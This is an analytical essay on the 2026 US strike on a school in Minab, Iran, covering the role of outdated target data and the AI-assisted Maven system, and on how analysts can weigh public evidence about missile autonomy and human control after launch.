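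The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The school later had its own entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the building as a military target. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used that data to produce the coordinates.

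Some people in the US military had the correct information. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the people who develop targets did not know. Zachary Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," to supply targets at the start of the war.

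A UN fact-finding mission announced in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Its investigators said that US forces had acted recklessly (Reuters, 2026, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*). The mission also rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted the building. US forces could have done so without knowing it was a school, and the mission named the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack.

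The US government has not published its own findings. The investigating officer submitted a report in April, and in October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). President Trump has said that he did not think the United States was responsible, but also that old intelligence was a possible cause. Most of what is known about the American side therefore comes from anonymous officials, though the satellite images and the UN findings support the main point, that the missiles hit the building their planners had chosen.

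### Whether AI chose the school

American planners used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir and partly powered by Anthropic's AI model Claude. The system suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). AI may therefore have helped suggest the school as a target, but the Post did not establish that it did. The United States had been building lists of Iranian targets for decades, and a former senior official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on one.

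Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI would probably have avoided it, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. That is plausible, but the software would have had to run the search and someone would have had to act on the result. By contrast, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* raises the possibility that Maven took in the old label without checking it, which may have made an existing error look like the result of fresh analysis.

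A similar mistake happened in 1999 without any of this technology. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. On present evidence, the Minab strike looks more like the Belgrade bombing than a case of a machine choosing its own target.

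People also approved the strikes on Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Under normal procedure, lawyers review each target and a senior commander signs off. The Post could not establish who approved the school as a target. The procedure required human approval, but approval based on outdated data did not protect the children.

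### Why a link would not have saved the school

Accounts of the strike do not give the version of the Tomahawk, so it is unclear whether it had the two-way link. If it did, and a controller was watching, a status message would have shown a healthy missile on course for an approved target. If the controller had looked up the target, the database would have described a military building. Nothing had changed since launch, so the controller would have had no new fact to notice.

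News from Iran that morning would not have helped much either. State media announced at 10:15 that schools were closing, and witnesses cited by Airwars put the first missile at about 11:16 or 11:20. At Tomahawk speed, a missile that hit at 11:16 would have been launched after the announcement unless it flew more than about 880 km. The announcement could have warned planners that children all over Iran were on their way home, but only someone who already knew what the building was would have connected it with this target.

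Just Security asks whether the military released the second and third missiles without reassessing the first strike. The answer depends partly on the time between the strikes. Accounts conflict, but a short interval is better supported. A father told the Post that he heard further blasts five or ten seconds after the first, and an injured teacher quoted by Airwars said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. In another account, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and called their parents, which would take several minutes, but several accounts place those calls before any missile hit the school.

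The missiles were less than a minute apart, and even the quick response described earlier took 90 seconds, so nobody could have seen what the first one did and turned the second away.

A picture of a sports field and brightly painted walls from the missile's camera might have made someone stop, though a person expecting a naval base may not notice a playground. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm who called in thousands of airstrikes, said it was common to rely on outdated imagery, according to The Intercept (2026). An analyst would have had to compare new pictures with old ones to see that the building had changed, and had far more time to do that before launch than during flight.

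Albergotti describes a late check of this kind, in which reviewers look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they see something odd, can ask for software to compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. The procedure also has a gap, because it calls for the comparison only after a reviewer becomes suspicious, and a reviewer may have no reason for suspicion without it.

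Checking every target would have been possible but would have taken a lot of analysts' time. Central Command hit 5,500 targets in the first 12 days, or about 460 a day. If checking each target properly takes an hour, which is a guess, that would take 57 analysts working eight hours a day. The New York Times reports that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at commands like this one, though those analysts have other work. The Pentagon had also cut the office that was updating its lists of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals. Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date.

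Errors in a target list do not increase with flight time. If one target in a hundred on a list of 5,500 is wrong, the military will attack 55 wrong targets whether its missiles fly for a minute or an hour. A link to the missile helps with such errors only if the person using it has information that the planners did not have or did not use.

### Weapons that people turned away

Late intervention has averted harm in other cases. During the Gaza war of 2008–09, the Israeli military released videos that it said showed its crews steering missiles into open ground after civilians appeared near the target. In March 2011, British Tornado crews on their way to a target in Libya held their weapons after receiving new information that civilians were in the area. The British crews could still turn back because they had not fired, so their case supports delaying the launch as much as it supports keeping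 a link to the missile after launch.

The Israeli videos are better evidence that a link helps, because the weapons were already in the air. They show that a person can recognize a new danger and act on it in seconds. But the Israeli military chose which videos to publish, and they do not show how often crews saw civilians too late or not at all.

In 2018, a British Reaper drone fired at three Islamic State fighters in Syria, and a civilian on a motorcycle rode into the area at the last moment. The operators had a camera on the target and could steer the weapon, but they did not have enough time to steer it away. The British government concluded that the strike had killed the rider.

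In all of these cases, the crew was already paying attention to the target. A Tomahawk's controllers may be watching a dozen missiles, with no live picture of any target. Navy tests have shown that controllers can redirect the missile, but public examples of anyone calling off a Tomahawk in combat to avoid harming civilians are hard to find. Navies may not announce them, since doing so could reveal how the data link works.

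### What an operator needs in order to judge

An operator's intervention counts as judgment only if the operator has fresh information about the target, time to think about it, authority to act and a better option for the missile. Lacking any one of these can make the other three useless.

| Case | Fresh information | Time | Authority | Usable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Misleading, from the system's own software | About a minute | Yes | Hold fire |
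| Israeli diversions, 2008–09 | Live video | Enough, just | Yes | Open ground |
| Reaper in Syria, 2018 | Live video | Too little | Yes | Too late to use one |
| Minab, 2026 | No sign that anyone in the strike had any | Too little between missiles | Not public | Not public |

To check a target during flight, operators need information that is independent as well as recent. The Patriot crew's data was seconds old, but it came from the software whose classification they needed to check. In Minab, a controller who looked the target up again minutes before impact would have found the same old mistake. A different sensor, or an analyst who has not seen the original label, is more useful than checking the same file again.

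A military could give controllers more authority to stop an attack than to start a new one. Diverting a Tomahawk into empty sea by mistake wastes an expensive missile and perhaps an opportunity, but mistakenly sending it to a new target can kill people whom nobody meant to attack. It would make sense to let any controller divert a missile to a safe point that planners have already chosen, and to require a commander's approval for anything else. Commanders who punish controllers for every wasted missile would discourage them from using this authority.

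These conditions apply before launch too. The officers who approved targets in Iran had the authority to leave a building off the list. But they lacked current information about the school, and if Cohen's sources are right, commanders chose not to take the time to get it. Like pressing a button during flight, selecting a target before launch does not by itself prove that a person had control.

Approval records do not show whether an operator assessed the targets or chose arbitrarily. Suppose that software recommends 100 targets and five are wrong. One operator studies them and rejects four of the wrong ones and one good one. Another rejects five at random and catches, on average, one wrong target in every four such batches. Both have approved 95 percent of the recommendations. To tell them apart, a military would have to include known errors in exercises and count how many each operator catches.

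## How analysts assess claims about missile control and autonomy

A military that tested its operators this way would probably keep the results secret. People outside government have to use other evidence to work out what a missile does after launch, and each kind leaves out something important.

### What each kind of source can show

| Source | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
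|---|---|---|
| Government test report | Whether the missile hit under stated conditions, and what broke | How the missile treats objects that are not targets |
| Budget document | What equipment a military is paying for, and when | Whether the equipment works |
| Manufacturer's statement | Which functions the maker offers | How often they work, and who picks the target |
| Wreckage | Which sensors, radios and computers were on board | How the crew had set them for that flight |
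| Combat report or video | That someone used the weapon, and roughly what it hit | Who selected the target, and when contact ended |
| Survey | How common a function is among the weapons it covers | Anything about weapons it leaves out |

A statement is more convincing when it goes against the interests of the person making it. A senior Navy weapons official had no reason to exaggerate when he called the Tomahawk's early link "insufficient." The Pentagon's test office is credible on LRASM partly because it reported failures.

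Wreckage comes disproportionately from weapons that failed, since a missile that works destroys most of the evidence. In early 2026, Iraqis captured an almost intact LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone, according to The Aviationist (2026). Such a find can reveal a great deal about the hardware, but the software may change soon afterward. In May, Shield AI (2026), an American defense company, announced that a Pentagon office had chosen its Hivemind software to let LUCAS drones attack in swarms. The drone captured in Iraq was in use before the announcement, so it is poor evidence of how a LUCAS with Hivemind would behave.

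Combat reports often give the number of weapons fired, but that number alone is not enough to determine whether people chose the targets. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets in Russia in three months, according to a defense source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet has an AI-enabled optical system for detecting, tracking and engaging targets by itself, so it is possible that nobody chose any of them. But people could also have chosen them all, since 10,000 in three months is about 110 a day. At five minutes each, that would take about nine hours of work a day, which two people could share.

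An analyst can weigh a piece of evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)**

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a country has a missile that uses AI to recognize targets, and the government then announces that it has one. If the government would announce this 90 percent of the time when it had the missile and 60 percent of the time when it didn't, the announcement raises the analyst's estimate only to 39 percent. Suppose instead that someone recovers a missile with a camera and an image-processing computer. If this would happen 80 percent of the time when the country had the AI missile and 10 percent of the time when it didn't, the discovery raises the estimate to 77 percent.

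Now suppose five news outlets carry the announcement and the analyst counts each as new evidence. The estimate climbs to 76 percent, almost as high as with the wreckage, although the analyst has learned nothing beyond the original announcement. (The percentages are made up.)

### SIPRI's survey

In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) surveyed 381 military systems for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The systems were in use or under development in 12 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The researchers used only open sources, which ranged from industry guides and interviews to YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system and color-coded the information by reliability, but they had trouble finding or confirming details for many systems.

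The survey counts functions. A drone that can only land by itself belongs in it, as does a gun that can find and shoot down missiles. Of the 381 systems, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. The researchers found 154 systems that used autonomy for some part of targeting:

| What the system can do | Number |
|---|---|
| Helps an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
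| Helps an operator, but may also be able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Finds targets for others, and carries no weapon as far as is known | 24 |

The 31 unclear cases in the third row make a large difference to the result. Without the systems in the last row, between 38 and 62 percent of the remaining 130 could attack by themselves, depending on how many of those 31 can. Most of the 31 are air-defense systems. The 49 systems that clearly can attack by themselves are also mostly defensive, protecting ships, vehicles or bases from incoming fire. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons the researchers knew could find and attack targets by themselves.

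These numbers are easy to misquote. UNA-UK (2018), a British group that supports the United Nations, wrote that SIPRI had identified "at least 381 autonomous systems." But more than half of the 381 carried no weapon, and SIPRI found that only about one in eight could clearly attack without an operator.

Boulanin and Verbruggen left cruise missiles and other guided munitions out of their survey's dataset because mapping them "would have been a study in itself." They discuss some guided munitions separately but describe that sample as non-representative. The survey is therefore good evidence that autonomy was common in air defense by 2017, but it provides almost no evidence about how common autonomy was in long-range strike missiles.

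The dataset also stops in April 2017, when the researchers found machine learning for target recognition only in experiments. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the Dutch peace organization PAX, describes only ten weapons, picked to show how varied such systems are, so it can't show what share of all weapons have a given ability. Much of the public evidence on the weapons used in Ukraine consists of studies of individual weapons.

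### Why one weapon gets several labels

BAE Systems lists ATACMS, an American ballistic missile, among weapons that use "autonomous engagement." The company also notes that the Pentagon has long classed such weapons as semi-autonomous or not autonomous. The two labels are compatible because BAE Systems describes what the missile does after launch, while the Pentagon classifies weapons by who chose the target.

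The company's list also includes APKWS, a small rocket that homes in on a laser spot. Someone has to keep the spot on the target until the rocket hits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to laser-guided munitions that an operator guides manually. A reader who saw only the company's label might wrongly think the rocket works without an operator.

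Even sources that classify weapons by technical ability can disagree, because they set different thresholds. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote a 2017 British definition, under which an autonomous system understands "higher-level intent" and chooses its own course of action. They also quote the ICRC's definition, which requires only that a weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Harpy, which only matches radar signals, is autonomous under the ICRC's definition but falls far short of the British one.

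Other sources classify a weapon by what its owners intend, as the US directive does for semi-autonomous weapons, or by what a crew did in a particular attack, as in the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya. Each basis needs different evidence. Tests and wreckage can show what a missile can do. An analyst needs manuals, training material or orders to learn what its owners intend. What a crew did is the hardest to establish, because it requires records of the particular attack, including what the crew entered before launch. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for another, such as calling an attack autonomous because the drone's computer could have carried it out alone.

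### Five questions to ask about any claim

It is usually more useful to set the label aside and ask:

1. Who chose the target, and how narrowly? The answer could be a set of coordinates, one ship, a particular formation or any object of some type.
2. What can people change after launch, until when, and who has the authority to do it?
3. What does the missile do without a link?
4. What does the onboard software decide?
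5. Who tested the missile, and under what conditions?

An honest answer to some of these will often be "unknown." That is still progress if the original claim implied an answer.

### "75 percent or higher"

In June 2026, Shield AI's president, Ryan Tseng, said that munitions using the company's Hivemind autonomy software hit their targets at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts, compared with under 5 percent for GPS-guided munitions under enemy jamming, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. The figures are the company's own and concern loitering munitions in Ukraine.

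Shield AI has probably worked under real jamming. Fortune (2025) reported that Shield AI's V-BAT drone passed rigorous Ukrainian jamming tests in 2024. The company says V-BATs flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 and identified over 200 Russian targets. These figures do not support the 75 percent figure, because identifying a target is different from hitting one.

The combat record behind the claim may be short. In September 2025, a Shield AI manager told Janes (2025), a defense publisher, that the company was testing V-BAT in Ukraine with a Ukrainian strike weapon. This would be the first time anyone had put Hivemind into another company's hardware there, and he expected the two systems to be in service together by the end of the year. If the 75 percent comes from weapons like this one, they had been in combat for at most nine months, and probably closer to six.

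A hit rate is also less certain when it is based on fewer attacks. If 15 of 20 munitions hit, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 89 percent. If 750 of 1,000 hit, the range is 72 to 78 percent.

The hit rate also depends heavily on which munitions the company counted. Suppose Ukraine launches 100, air defenses and breakdowns stop 40 on the way, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The hit rate is 75 percent among those that reached the target area but only 45 percent among those launched. Another manufacturer's claim from the same month has this problem. Cambridge Aerospace, a British company, said its Skyhammer interceptor drone was 70 percent effective, and an executive explained that this was "the totality of all of our activity" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Cambridge Aerospace says Skyhammer turbojet interceptor UAV 70% effective*). That could combine combat with test flights, which are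 usually easier.

Even a well-measured hit rate would not show whether a person or the munition chose the targets. A munition that uses its camera to reach coordinates chosen by a person could have a 75 percent hit rate, and so could one that picks its own target. The second might reach that rate more easily because more objects count as hits. If it has an independent 50 percent chance of finding and hitting each truck, it succeeds half the time when only one particular truck counts, but 75 percent of the time when either of two trucks counts.

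Shield AI's *Hivemind* product page advertises "autonomous mission execution" where GPS and communications are jammed. This partly answers the third question, since the company claims the weapon continues its mission without a link. It doesn't answer the first, because the mission could be to strike one selected building or to search for vehicles. In the arrangement Janes described, V-BAT passes target data to the strike weapon, so a person watching V-BAT's pictures may choose the target, but it is not known whether anyone does.

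The comparison with jammed GPS munitions is fair only if both kinds of weapon attacked similar targets under similar jamming. It also compares Hivemind with weapons that the enemy has already largely defeated, which makes almost any other form of navigation look good. The company has a commercial interest in emphasizing jamming because it sells a product to customers who face it. *Shield AI president* (Taylor, 2026) reports that another executive, Brandon Tseng, said in May that "the vast majority, if not 99%" of American military systems fail when GPS and communications are jammed.

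An analyst looking for a second source might find *Shield AI's Hivemind AI Enables Autonomous Strike Drones Used in Conflict Zones* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. It states as fact that munitions with Hivemind have been far more effective in Ukraine. But a computer wrote the entry from news coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organization's view. The entry also describes a demonstration of Hivemind on Destinus's Hornet drone. Ukraine has used thousands of a different drone called the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy. An analyst who confused the two would wrongly credit Hivemind with the 10,000 attacks made by Perennial Autonomy's drone.

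### Iran's "AI-powered" missiles

On August 10, 2026, Brigadier General Hossein Mohebbi, the spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, described new abilities of Iranian missiles. The headline from the Iranian state broadcaster Al-Alam, *حرس الثورة : صواريخنا قادرة على تغيير مسارها وأهدافها في منتصف التحليق* (2026), says the missiles can change both their path and their targets in mid-flight. The headline in the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje, *IRGC tvrdi da iranske rakete "mogu mijenjati pravac" u letu* (2026), mentions only a change of direction.

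Evading an interceptor and changing targets are very different abilities. A warhead can swerve around an interceptor and return to its original aim point without a communications link or a new decision. Changing the target requires a person with a link, a stored list of alternatives or software that picks a target. The launch in Oslobođenje's picture is credited to the Chinese military, so the picture doesn't help establish which ability Iran has.

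Two days later, Press TV's *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026), also from Iranian state media, promoted "AI-powered missile guidance." That phrase could refer to the image matching that older cruise missiles use to navigate, or to software that chooses among ships. Only the software would affect who selects the target.

The most specific claim came in December, when the Revolutionary Guards displayed an upgraded Paveh cruise missile in Mashhad. Iran's Tasnim news agency reported that Paveh missiles can now exchange information in flight and attack as a swarm. In *Iran unveils missiles that can ‘talk’ to each other*, an article for the Emirati newspaper Gulf News, Stephen N R notes that Tasnim did not establish whether the missile makes its own decisions, and that Iran has not shown the new abilities under independently verified combat conditions.

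Iran did display a missile, but its 1,650 km range and its ability to communicate with other missiles are only claims. It is not known how the missiles would use any information they share. They might use it to arrive at the same time, to take over the target of a missile that has been shot down, or to attack something that one of them has detected. Only in the last case would they be likely to hit a target that no person had selected. None of this needs AI, since the American Golden Horde bombs coordinated using fixed rules.

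A link between missiles also does not necessarily let people control them. At Tomahawk speed, a 1,650 km flight takes almost two hours. If the missiles can exchange data only with each other, they could stay in contact for the whole flight without anyone in Iran being able to call them off.

Better evidence could come from a crashed missile whose radio could receive signals from a ground station or a satellite. If radar tracks showed one missile turning toward another's target just after air defenses shot the other down, that would be good evidence of coordination, but it would not show whether planners had approved the switch beforehand.

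### The Tomahawk as a well-documented case

The Tomahawk Block IV is much better documented in public, mainly because people with different interests have described it. They include a naval officer who liked its control system, an official who criticized its data link, and the manufacturer.

| Question | Munitions with Hivemind | Upgraded Paveh | Tomahawk Block IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target, and how narrowly? | Unknown | Unknown | People, down to a set of coordinates |
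| What can people change after launch? | Unknown | Unknown. The reported link is between missiles | Target, route and timing, while fuel and time last |
| What happens without a link? | It continues its mission, according to the company | Unknown | It follows stored instructions, which are not public |
| What does the software decide? | How to navigate. Possibly more | Unknown | How to follow the route, but not what to hit |
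| Who tested it, and how? | The company reports combat results | No independently verified demonstration | The Navy and the manufacturer, on American ranges |

Controllers can redirect a Block IV after launch, as the Navy has shown with real missiles. The new radios are expected to make the link more dependable, but this has not yet been shown. Outsiders do not know how often the link works today or whether anyone has used it in combat to spare civilians. Even for this missile, the public knows least about what happens when contact fails.

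### What an inspection could verify

Suppose two anti-ship missiles have the same seeker, computer and warhead. The crew has loaded one with a description of a particular frigate and a small area to search. The other has a file that allows it to attack any warship in an area of 1,000 square kilometers. Under US policy the first is semi-autonomous and the second is autonomous, but the crew could change either missile's classification by loading a new file.

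Any agreement to limit autonomous weapons is hard to check because the files on a missile can be changed quickly. Inspectors under nuclear arms treaties could count missiles and launchers, which take months to build and are difficult to hide. An inspector who read the file on an anti-ship missile would not know whether it had been changed by the next day.

Inspecting a missile's hardware is much better for ruling abilities out than for confirming them. A missile with no sensor that can detect a target cannot choose one, whatever its software, and a missile with no receiver cannot take new orders. An inspector could therefore confirm that a simple rocket flies only to stored coordinates. It is harder to rule out target selection in missiles that have a seeker, and militaries want more of these to hit moving targets.

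Records made before launch could help analysts check these claims. A military could compute a hash of each mission file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit the hash with a third party. If the attack later came under investigation, the military would hand over the file, and investigators could check that it matched the hash and see how narrowly the crew had defined the target. They would still have to trust that the missile had flown with that file. Militaries would also resist giving outsiders a record of every launch, even as a hash.

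Current practice falls far short of this, even in the United States, which publishes more about its policy than most countries. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review, but it stopped answering that question after the 2023 policy update. In August 2023, a senior official told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," but would not elaborate because the details were classified.

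An outsider therefore can't tell whether an American missile passed senior review or whether officials exempted it as semi-autonomous or waived its review. The Pentagon could publish yearly totals for each group without naming any weapon or revealing how it works. If the totals showed many exemptions for missiles with seekers, Congress and the public would at least know to ask who chooses those missiles' targets.
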